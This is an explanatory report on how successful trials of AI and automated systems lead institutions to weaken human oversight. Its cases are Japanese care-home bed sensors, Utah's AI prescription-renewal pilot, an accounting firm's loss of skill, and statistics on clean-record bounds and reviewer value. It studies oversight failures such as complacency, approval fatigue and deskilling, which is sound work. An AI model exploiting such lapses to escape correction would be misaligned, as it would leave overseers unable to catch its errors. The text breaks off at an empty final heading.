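# How successful validation of AI systems can erode human oversight

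## How can passing a trial weaken human oversight?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch its work and have the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. Companies and public bodies often promise this oversight when they introduce a system, before anyone knows how well it will perform. The promise becomes harder to keep once the system has done well in trials and daily use, because paying people to watch it looks like a waste.

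This happened on a small scale at a group home in the Japanese city of Shizuoka. Its night staff used to check on residents every two hours, leaning in close to see whether they were breathing, which sometimes woke them. The home then fitted bed sensors that report sleep, breathing, heartbeat and getting up. Shizuoka City's *介護現場DX推進事業 業務報告資料*, a report on a municipal project to modernise care work, describes how staff kept up their rounds for two weeks to compare what they saw with what the screen showed, then replaced the rounds with checks of the screen. The time spent on checks fell from about 20 minutes a day to under five. The report also gives a reference example of a schedule that moves from hourly to two-hourly rounds but keeps hourly visits for residents who are dying, feverish, restless or likely to fall.

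Staff at the home felt less strain afterwards but worried about falls as much as before. At the same operator's other homes, where the project had not coached staff, the worry eased. Eight of 14 night workers there were very anxious about falls at first, and four of 11 were seven months later. The report treats this change as a warning sign, because these workers had come to see the sensor as a device that prevents falls, which it cannot reliably do. It cautions that expecting too much of the sensor could make falls more likely. The samples are very small, but there is a large literature on the same concern.

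### Validation and the forms of oversight

Validation means testing a system against stated criteria, before or during use, to decide whether people may rely on it. Shizuoka's two-week comparison was an informal validation, in which the criterion was that staff and care professionals together felt confident that a resident's readings were normal and that the screen reliably showed whether the resident was in bed.

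*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of oversight in which someone is explicitly assigned to monitor a system's operation and output, and to intervene when judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but having someone watch a screen doesn't meet the paper's standard for effectiveness unless it reduces harm.

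Oversight also comes in different strengths. A person may approve each action before it takes effect ("in the loop"), monitor the system as it runs with the power to step in ("on the loop"), or audit its results afterwards ("over the loop"). Each arrangement has a known weakness, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Approvers start to rubber-stamp when the volume is high, monitors become less vigilant over time, and auditors find harm to individuals late. An institution can therefore weaken oversight without dismissing anyone, by moving the same staff from approval to monitoring or from monitoring to audit.

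### Where the weakening can happen

Passing a trial weakens oversight most visibly when an institution or regulator then assigns fewer people, or none, to watch the system. Some organisations plan for this from the start. In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners, who worked in fields such as energy and defence, described human approval as the current default, and many expected to move to monitoring. One interviewee in energy wanted people in the loop at the beginning and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human". Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare has estimated how many more residents each night worker could look after in a nursing home with a monitor on every bed.

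In automation complacency, by contrast, supervisors keep their jobs but check the system less often than its risk of failure warrants, so they miss failures. Automation bias is a related fault in which people do check the system but follow its recommendation despite having evidence that it is wrong. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley grouped both under "misuse" of automation in 1997.

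Supervisors may also lose the ability to step in. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a system now does the work, and never-skilling is the failure of trainees to acquire the skill at all. Either one damages oversight even if the supervisor is alert and has plenty of time because, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out, assessing a system takes judgement at least partly independent of it.

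### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that success itself weakens human oversight. She wrote about industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice has to watch the machinery and take over when it goes wrong.

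Taking over manual control requires practised skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and it settles smoothly, while under a novice it swings back and forth around the target. These skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. The operator also needs to understand how the plant behaves, which people learn only by acting and seeing the result, and to know its current state. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for that state, whereas someone answering an alarm has to act on whatever is on the display. A takeover usually means that something has already failed, so it requires more skill than ordinary operation did.

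Bainbridge also argues that people are poor at monitoring automation. Citing vigilance studies, the paper says people can pay effective visual attention to a source on which little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators will not closely monitor a system that has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if the computer was given the job because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, no person can check each decision as it is made.

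Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their human operators. An institution with a newly validated system has a strong incentive to spend less on training. The resulting loss of skill may also take a generation to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, who rely on skills that their successors will have had no chance to learn.

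None of this makes the erosion of oversight inevitable. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift, simulator practice where that is impractical, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. By this argument, institutions that automate and do nothing to compensate should expect trouble. How often that happens is an empirical question. In a 2017 tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch argues from later accidents that the problems remain unsolved. Strauch had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, and accident files are a biased source because they include many cases in which people failed to correct a machine's failure but few in which a machine prevented a human mistake.

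### How one kind of weakening could cause another

If managers halve a team of supervisors, each remaining supervisor has more to watch, and fewer people get any practice. Parasuraman and Riley similarly argued that when managers and designers automate without regard for the effect on people, which they called "abuse" of automation, operators can come to rely on it too much. Supervisors who stop looking closely get less practice, and once they have lost the skill, they gain little from looking because they cannot judge what they see.

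A complacent reviewer who approves everything leaves a record with no interventions. A manager looking to save money may conclude from that record that the reviewer adds nothing, and could then end the review.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) traces part of this chain inside an accounting firm. In 2008 the firm adopted FAMSyst, software that calculated the depreciation of its clients' fixed assets and produced their tax reports. The software performed so well that queries from the tax office, once routine, nearly stopped. Accountants who were legally responsible for the reports began to submit them without examining them. The firm had appointed one "key user" to keep everyone's knowledge current, but the firm only encouraged the others to attend outside training and never assessed their skills. One accountant recalled that "there was no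 danger, because [FAMSyst] worked."

In 2015 managers replaced the software with a company-wide system that lacked the old one's specialised functions, and the key user left soon afterwards. Some months later clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The old software had always done this, and one accountant said the staff had not really known the step existed. The firm had to call in the old vendor's consultants and then made training compulsory. By mid-2017 skills were clearly improving.

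The firm suffered because its managers did not know how much their staff had come to depend on the software, which had not failed. However, this is a single firm, and the researchers reconstructed events from interviews that began after the trouble did, with no earlier measurement of anyone's skill. The case supports the idea that complacency leads to deskilling and that good results make managers lax about maintaining skills. It provides no evidence on whether firms dismiss supervisors because a system is reliable. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also acknowledge that strong professional norms, such as those in hospitals, could outweigh organisational complacency.

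*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. Users of these agents face repeated requests for permission until they stop paying attention to what they approve, a state known as "approval fatigue". The paper also describes a possible loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so training could reinforce the effects of poor oversight. This is a position paper that assembles other people's findings, and it calls the loop "potential". All the links described here are also hypotheses, and theevidence for them is of very uneven quality.

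### Erosion and justified reduction

Reducing supervision is justified as long as what is left is enough for the remaining risk. Oversight erodes when it falls below that level.

Suppose, for example, that a system handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 100 of them wrong, and supervisors catch 90 of the errors. Ten get through. A better version then makes only ten errors. If the supervisors relax and catch half of these, five get through, so the public is safer even though the supervisors are doing a worse job. If they stop checking altogether, ten get through, as many as before, and the only benefit of the better system is saved labour. Whether either outcome counts as erosion depends on how easily someone could have caught the remaining errors and how much harm they do, since five missed brain haemorrhages warrant closer supervision than five misspelt names.

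Checking a reliable system less often may be a reasonable use of time, so calling it complacency requires a standard for how often an operator should check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often an ideal operator would look at the automated task in a flight-simulation exercise and assigns a penalty to departures from that rate. Losing a skill matters when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see no harm in drivers forgetting how to change gears by hand once cars do it for them.

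By this standard, the Shizuoka case is hard to judge. A worker on a round sees each resident for a moment every two hours and may wake them, while a sensor tracks them all night, so fewer rounds could well mean closer monitoring. But according to the city's own report, the sensor cannot get breathing and heart readings from some residents, misses some movements and will not stop every fall. The report recommends that people at high risk of falling, among others, still receive a visit every two hours. Yet its sample rule sheet lets staff skip that visit for several residents marked as fall risks if the screen shows nothing unusual, relying on alerts for getting up or a floor sensor to summon help. Undisturbed sleep may justify skipping these visits, but the report has no count of falls before and after the change, which is needed to judge.

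### What would count as evidence

The thesis is that good results cause institutions and supervisors to reduce oversight further than the remaining risk allows. It would be strong evidence for this if an institution cut staff, cited a trial as its reason, and then suffered harm that those staff would probably have prevented. So would experiments in which people check less as a system becomes more reliable and miss failures that a sensible checking schedule would have caught. Evidence of lost skill would come from comparing how well the same people work unaided before and after a period with the system, for instance if doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies without AI once they were used to having it.

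Other findings would count against the thesis. Institutions might keep their supervisors after a successful trial, or move them to work where they are more useful. Harm might stay the same or fall after supervision is cut, over a period long enough to include the rare failures. Regular drills might preserve skills without being too great a burden. Oversight might also weaken for reasons unrelated to validation. A shortage of care workers would reduce night staffing whether or not the sensors worked, and a study that ignored the shortage would wrongly attribute the reduction to the trial.

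If supervisors report few failures, the system may rarely fail or the supervisors may have stopped looking, and the log would be the same in both cases. Telling these apart requires a check that does not rely on those supervisors, such as planted errors, a second reviewer who cannot see the first one's verdict, or a period with the system switched off. The accounting firm unintentionally ran such a check when it retired its software after seven years.

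## Does a successful trial justify using fewer supervisors?

A successful trial justifies using fewer supervisors only if it shows what happens when there are fewer of them. Most trials test a new system together with attentive staff, such as the workers who stood by during trials in Japan's care homes, so a good result is evidence for the system and the staff together. The more the staff contributed to that result, the less reason there is to expect it with fewer or less attentive staff.

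### What a trial measures

Utah is running a trial of this kind with prescription renewals. Since January 2026, an AI service from Doctronic has questioned patients who want to renew a prescription and judged whether to approve the renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how doctors will gradually review fewer renewals. They review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the system passes difficult cases to a doctor. The plan lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but the list gives no passing score for any of them.

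Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. The figure then rose to 97%, but only because a renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor approved it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites later figures, which journalists obtained after the company gave them to the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, and both reviewing doctors disagreed with it on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns.

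In April the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good defence of the pilot as it stood, but the plan later withdraws that review. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) reported that three more pilots could also end with AI providing care plans and medication without human review.

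Agreement between doctors and an AI is also weaker evidence that the AI is right if the doctors have seen its answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, discusses 102,059 online primary-care visits in which clinicians chose one of the AI's suggested diagnoses 84.2% of the time. They could see the suggestions, so the figure measures how often they accepted them, not how often the AI was right.

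### How much a clean record proves

A system that never fails during a trial could still have a failure rate well above zero. The statistical "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at about 3/n after n independent tests without a failure.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least one time in 20. For small p, the chance is about e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

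After 300 clean cases the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. If the system then handles 10,000 cases a year, 300 clean cases are consistent with 100 failures a year, and 3,000 are consistent with ten. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, quotes the rule for this bound from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

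Even if Utah's first 250 patients had all received error-free renewals, the true error rate could still have been as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 error-free renewals, it could have been as high as 0.24%. The monthly checks would add to this evidence slowly. If the service handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 50 of them, and doctors would need five years of error-free samples to reach 3,000.

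What counts as a case also depends on what the trial is testing. A care home that tries a bed sensor on ten residents for 30 nights has 300 nights of data, but for testing whether the sensor detects falls, n is the number of falls. If there were six falls and the sensor detected them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut is too rough for such small numbers.) The rule also requires independent events with a constant probability, as O’Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. If success depends mainly on the resident, as it may with the breathing and heart readings in Shizuoka, 30 nights with the same ten people provide little more information than one night.

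Treating an upper bound as a best guess, however, can lead to bad decisions. Suppose managers are choosing between a system with 300 clean cases and a manual procedure known to fail 0.5% of the time. The bound of 1% makes the system look worse. But if they start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, their estimate after 300 clean cases is about 0.33%, which makes the system look better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that deliberately conservative bounds can backfire in this way. They recommend using all the available information, which helps the case for withdrawing supervisors if the same system has already worked well for a long time in similar places, but hurts it if the system has a known weakness that the trial was too small to expose.

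### The staff's share of the result

Most systems fail sometimes, and staff catch some of the failures. Suppose a bed sensor misses 2% of falls. During the trial, staff on their rounds find 70% of the missed falls. The other 30%, or 0.6% of all falls, go unnoticed.

After the trial, the home cuts its rounds or the staff become less careful, and the staff now find only 30% of the falls the sensor misses. The share of all falls that go unnoticed rises to 70% of 2%, or 1.4%, although the sensor works as well as before. To keep that share at 0.6%, the home would need a sensor that missed only about 0.86% of falls (0.6 divided by 0.7).

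| Hypothetical arrangement, per 1,000 falls | Sensor misses | Staff find | Nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the trial: staff find 70% of missed falls | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Afterwards: staff find 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| No rounds at all | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Staff find 30%, with a better sensor | 8.6 | 2.6 | 6 |

If a trial records only the final outcome, the home cannot tell these situations apart. Six unnoticed falls per thousand could result from a mediocre sensor and diligent staff, or from an excellent sensor and staff who contribute nothing. Ending the rounds would be harmless only in the second case. The home therefore needs a separate record of the falls that staff found and the sensor missed. It also needs an independent count, such as a review of video, because falls that both the staff and the sensor miss are never logged.

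The home also can't assume that a better sensor will leave the staff as alert as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If a new sensor halved the miss rate to 1%, but the staff went from catching 70% of the missed falls to catching 30%, then 0.7% of all falls would go unnoticed, slightly more than the 0.6% before the upgrade.

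### When people and machines miss the same things

The 70% in this example is the share of the sensor's missed falls that staff find. Managers are more likely to know the share of all falls that staff find, and may be tempted to use that number instead. The substitution is valid only if whether staff miss a fall is independent of whether the sensor misses it.

Suppose that staff working alone would find 70% of all falls but only 40% of those the sensor misses, because a resident who slides quietly to the floor is hard for either to detect. Then 1.2% of falls go unnoticed, twice what the managers expected. If staff come only when the alarm sounds, they find none of the falls the sensor misses, and 2% go unnoticed. But if staff are particularly good at finding the falls that sensors miss, and find 90% of them, only 0.2% go unnoticed.

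In Utah, the doctors and the AI could make the same mistakes because the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctors would probably not learn of it. Nonalgorithmic also cites medical researchers who found no evidence in public materials that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes.

An AI can lead the person checking it to make the same mistakes it does. In a mammography experiment that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes, radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, also found that wrong advice lowered accuracy, but the most experienced doctors were not misled.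 A trial with senior staff may therefore overestimate the share of the AI's errors that junior staff will catch when they take over.

### When conditions change

A trial result also goes out of date when the system changes. In Utah, the reviewing doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and Fierce Healthcare quotes a co-founder of Doctronic as saying the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs to the list once it has shown that the service is safe. Both changes might be sensible, but the early reviews would then describe a more cautious system with a shorter list of drugs than the one in use. Changes can also reduce risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, had come off the list after safety concerns.

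When an AI becomes less accurate, the decline does more harm if there are fewer supervisors. If the hypothetical sensor's miss rate doubled to 4%, perhaps because new residents moved differently, the share of unnoticed falls would rise by 0.6 percentage points with the trial's staff and by 1.4 points with the less attentive staff. The less attentive staff would also take longer to realise that anything had changed. Checking a sample of cases helps, but a small sample can miss the decline. If an AI's error rate tripled from 1% to 3%, a monthly sample of 50 cases would contain no errors about one month in five.

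### The case for withdrawal

A trial can overstate how safe it is to remove supervisors, but removing them may still be justified because their time has other uses, which can matter a great deal in health care. Doctronic told Utah in its proposal that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary-care doctors in at least some areas. A slow, careful check can also cause harm, because patients who cannot get a renewal may go without their medicine.

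Catching each error also takes longer as a system improves. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each case and catches half of the errors. If one case in 50 contains an error, catching one takes a little over eight hours of work. If one case in 1,000 does, it takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. A hospital could well prevent more harm by having the reviewer spend those weeks with patients.

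Reviewers also introduce errors when they overrule a system that was right. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, so review reduces errors only if ec is larger than (1 − e)f.

If an AI system gets 2% of answers wrong and a reviewer corrects 70% of those errors, the reviewer can spoil up to about 1.4% of the correct answers before doing more harm than good. If the system's error rate falls to 0.2%, that limit falls to 0.14%, or about one correct answer in 700. A reviewer who was useful at first can therefore start doing more harm than good, even while correcting the same share of errors and spoiling the same share of correct answers as before.

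### Do reviewers improve on AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

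The average combines two opposite effects. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but 0.46 better than the people alone when the people were better. One team of researchers found both effects using the same experimental design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

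Most of those experiments predate generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They found that people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, this time by 0.35. Only 171 of their 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the shortfall shrank to 0.20 when they left out outlying experiments. Some errors may remain because AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with small human audits, but these are unlikely to reverse a result so close to the earlier one.

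Recent medical trials mostly fit the pattern. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, written cases to diagnose. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. When the doctor was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctors corrected only 85 of 178 answers. But just one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, perhaps because the doctors had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion.

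Doctors in the trial's AI group got only 25.4% right before they saw the AI's suggestion, compared with 37.2% for doctors with no AI. The trial was not designed to explain this gap, and chance may account for some of it, but doctors may also try less hard when they expect help.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial that Bentegeac and colleagues cite for comparison, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on the workflow. The AI alone scored 90%. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI correctly classified all 100 cases of a severe valve disease on heart scans, but cardiologists who used it diagnosed no more cases than before. By the rule of three, the AI could still miss up to 3% of such cases. One of the study's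 authors works for the company Echo IQ.

There are exceptions, including some in which people alone did much worse than the AI. In the quiz experiment *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly. Teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team.

The people overruled both of their AI systems in only 7.7% of final answers. They contributed mostly by choosing well between the answers they were offered.

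Dividing the work also seems to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters were less accurate than an AI, but a hybrid that took some ratings from the AI and others from people was more accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this is only a correlation. In a study of sleep recordings, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), teams did not usually beat the AI at marking individual events. But people who checked the AI's output afterwards as quality control, with an explanation of that output, often beat the AI on the totals that matter clinically.

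These experiments are good evidence against giving a weaker reviewer the final word on every case. They are weaker evidence about supervision in general, because they mostly measure average performance, but supervisors are often there to prevent rare and serious failures. Suppose a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrong correction. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, review then does more good than harm if kec is larger than (1 − e)f. With k at 100, the reviewer of the system that errs 0.2% of the time could wrongly change 14% of its correct answers and still do more good than harm.

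The form of supervision also matters. A doctor can replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, but a care worker on a round can only add to the falls that a sensor detects. At worst, the worker wastes time and wakes somebody up. Bentegeac and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about replacing doctors from written cases, which present tidy information about a single diagnosis. The comparison with unaided doctors may also favour the AI if those doctors have already lost some skill by using AI elsewhere.

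### When withdrawal follows from the evidence

The most direct way to justify reduced supervision is to test it in a trial. The Swedish mammography trial did this by comparing AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. A care home operator could randomly assign some homes to make fewer rounds and run the trial until the novelty wears off. Someone would have to count falls and injuries without relying on the sensors or the night staff.

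Without such a trial, managers can still estimate the result from the system's miss rate and the share of those misses that the remaining staff will catch on an ordinary night. They should calculate it with pessimistic figures as well as best estimates. If the pessimistic result is no worse than the old arrangement, the evidence supports the cut. If it is somewhat worse, the cut may still be right, but managers should say that they are accepting some extra risk to save staff time. If only the best estimate looks acceptable, they have a reason to withdraw supervisors in stages and measure the outcome at each one.

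Evidence that reviewers make results worse can justify removing their power to overrule the system, if it comes from the same task and weights serious errors properly. It doesn't by itself justify having nobody audit the results or handle the cases that the system passes on.

The institution must also be able to tell when the evidence no longer applies, and to bring supervisors back when that happens. This means repeating the tests after a major update and having a sample of cases checked by reviewers who have not seen the system's answer. The sample has to be large enough to reveal a change that matters. If a service handles 1,000 cases a month and reviewers check 300 of them, they would find about three errors at an error rate of 1% and nine at 3%, assuming they catch every error. Most managers would notice that difference, and the service would still review 70% fewer cases than if it checked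 them all.

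## What happened to staffing in Japan's care homes after monitoring technology passed its trials?

Between 2018 and 2024, Japan's government reduced the number of staff that care homes need if they install monitoring technology. The first change affected only a bonus, but later ones lowered the legal minimum. The government relied on trials in which some homes managed with fewer workers. Yet in its latest study of private homes, only two of 12 went below the old minimum, and only by a count that left out some of the people at work. The home where a cut most clearly weakened supervision still had more staff than the old rules required.

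Japanese care homes are usually required by law to have at least one full-time-equivalent care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care, a staffing standard written as 3:1. Far fewer are on duty at any moment, because the same people cover every hour of the week. A home with 90 residents needs 30 full-time workers, and if each works 40 hours a week, an average of about seven are on duty at a time. Many homes also have a separate minimum for the night, when bed sensors and cameras are used most. The government revises these rules, and the fees that homes receive from public care insurance, every three years.

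### From a bonus to a lower minimum

In 2018 the government changed the requirements for a bonus for nursing homes that have more night staff than the law requires. Homes had previously needed one extra worker to qualify. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護ロボットの活用の促進*, a slide on promoting care robots, shows that they could now also qualify with 0.9 of an extra worker if sensors covered at least 15% of residents and a committee oversaw the sensors' safe use. Over a ten-hour night, the difference is one hour of one person's work.

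The 2021 revision went further, and the ministry cited trial results to support it. According to the ministry's summary, *令和３年度介護報酬改定の概要*, the revision lowered the monitoring coverage needed for the 0.9 option to 10%. It also added an option for homes that monitored every resident and gave all night staff intercoms or similar devices. These homes could earn the bonus with 0.6 of an extra worker, or 0.8 if they also used a new, lower minimum for night staffing.

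That lower minimum applied to conventional nursing homes, which are not divided into small living units. It was a fifth below the standard requirement, for instance 1.6 night workers instead of two in a home with 26 to 60 residents. The 1.6 is an average, so it could mean two workers for six hours of a ten-hour night and one for the other four. A home with up to 60 residents must always have at least one night worker, so one person may be alone with 60 residents for part of the night. A larger home must always have at least two.

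The revision also relaxed the requirement for a bonus that some homes receive for employing enough certified care workers. Homes that used several kinds of technology could now qualify with one certified worker for every seven residents instead of one for every six.

In 2024 the government extended the lower night minimum to geriatric health facilities, which offer nursing and rehabilitation. A ministry slide, *介護老人保健施設等における見守り機器等を導入した場合の夜間における人員配置基準の緩和*, shows the same cut from two workers to 1.6 if every resident has a sensor. For private homes that provide care, the government lowered the general standard from one worker for every three residents to 0.9. A home with 90 residents could then have 27 full-time workers instead of 30.

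| Year | Type of home | Usual requirement | Requirement with technology | Residents monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nursing homes (night bonus) | Minimum plus 1 | Minimum plus 0.9 | 15% |
| 2021 | Nursing homes (night bonus) | Minimum plus 1 | Minimum plus 0.9 | 10% |
| 2021 | Nursing homes (night bonus) | Minimum plus 1 | Minimum plus 0.6, or 0.8 with the lower minimum | All |
| 2021 | Conventional nursing homes with 26–60 residents (night minimum) | 2 | 1.6 | All |
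| 2024 | Geriatric health facilities (night minimum) | 2 | 1.6 | All |
| 2024 | Private homes with care (all staff) | 3:1 | 3:0.9 | All |

### How a company's proposal became a rule

The 3:0.9 standard began with SOMPO Care, a large operator of private homes. The Cabinet Office's *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023) records that on 20 December 2021 the company told a government working group on deregulation that technology could let homes provide good care with fewer staff than the law required. In June 2022 the Cabinet ordered the ministry to test the idea and decide by the end of fiscal 2023. The ministry ran trials, reported the results in November 2023 and proposed the new standard, which took effect with the 2024 revision.

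The wish to reduce staffing came before the evidence. Japan is short of care workers, and the government might have wanted a lower minimum even without sensors. But the ministry tested smaller staffs rather than assuming that a good sensor made them safe. It also resisted some of the pressure to go further. Members of the working group wanted to include nursing homes and to loosen the limit again before the next revision, but the draft policy first required separate trials for each type of home, with good results at several operators.

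The ministry's *特定施設（介護付き有料老人ホーム）等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化* gives the results for each home. Twelve homes run by SOMPO Care went from 2.49 to 2.88 residents per worker over about five months, which means about 14% fewer workers for the same number of residents. Five homes run by three other operators went from 2.73 to 2.86 over about two months, or about 5% fewer workers for the same number of residents.

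Only six of the 17 homes exceeded three residents per staff member (3:1). One home's ratio did not change, and another finished with slightly more staff per resident than it had at the start. The highest ratio was 3.30, which the ministry cited when it proposed 3:0.9. The national limit of 3.33 is thus based on the best result at a single home, and slightly exceeds it. However, each home is limited to the ratio its own test supports, so a home that reaches 3.2 in its test cannot go above that.

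Much of the saving in the first 12 homes came from dividing the work differently. Care workers' daytime work fell from 98% to 76% of the original total for all staff. But the homes had assigned some care workers to jobs such as cleaning and preparing meals, and their work equalled 17% of the original total. Total daytime work therefore fell by only about 6%. At night, when nobody had this role, work fell by 13%. The ministry attributes this to the monitors and to moving some night tasks to the daytime.

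The ministry found no significant correlation between a home's staffing ratio and its technology, its use of helpers, or the characteristics of its residents and staff. Because it studied only 17 homes, it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the trials provide evidence that some well-run homes can manage with fewer workers, but much weaker evidence that sensors make this possible.

During the SOMPO Care trial, the homes kept enough staff in the building to meet the normal standard, with some on standby. This was a sensible way to protect residents, but it meant the trial did not test what happens when the standby staff are gone.

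### The safeguards

A private home that wants to use the 3:0.9 standard must meet conditions in the ministry's *「指定居宅サービス等の事業の人員、設備及び運営に関する基準」等における生産性向上に先進的に取り組む特定施設等に係る人員配置基準の留意点について* (2024), a notice to local authorities. It must put a sensor in every room, give every care worker on shift an intercom or chat tool, use software for care records, and divide tasks sensibly among its staff.

The home then tests the new arrangement for at least three months. It has to meet the normal standard throughout, with some staff waiting in the building as in the earlier trials. A committee that includes care workers reviews accidents and near misses involving the devices, staff stress and breaks, and whether some residents still need regular visits. Staff check the equipment at set times, the manufacturer inspects it, and everyone receives training. The home also names people who can come in an emergency,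 normally within about 30 minutes.

At the end of the test the home compares the same residents and workers before and after:

- Care workers must spend a larger share of their time on direct care.
- Residents' scores for wellbeing and for daily and cognitive function must not fall.
- Working hours and overtime must both go down.
- Staff stress must not get worse, and staff must not report lower motivation.

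When a home passes, it notifies its local authority, which informs the ministry. The committee continues to meet at least every three months, and the home repeats the measurements at least once a year. If the home wants to reduce staff further, it has to run another test.

The lower night minimum for nursing homes has similar conditions. The ministry's *「厚生労働大臣が定める夜勤を行う職員の勤務条件に関する基準」のテクノロジーを導入する場合の夜間の人員配置基準における留意点について* (2021) adds that a home must decide which residents still need night rounds rather than stop them for everyone.

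These safeguards are stronger than those in the Utah prescription pilot, whose published benchmarks had no passing scores, but they have two weaknesses. First, the home must review accidents, but the four comparisons do not include the number of falls or injuries, so a home could pass while falls increased. Second, during the test a colleague in the same building can come immediately if two residents need help, but afterwards the colleague may be half an hour away, much too far to prevent a fall.

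A home may also leave out residents whose scores fell for reasons clearly unrelated to the test, such as a stroke, because it would be unfair to blame the new rota for those declines. But the home makes the first judgement about which declines are unrelated, and it also wants to reduce its staff.

### The 2026 study

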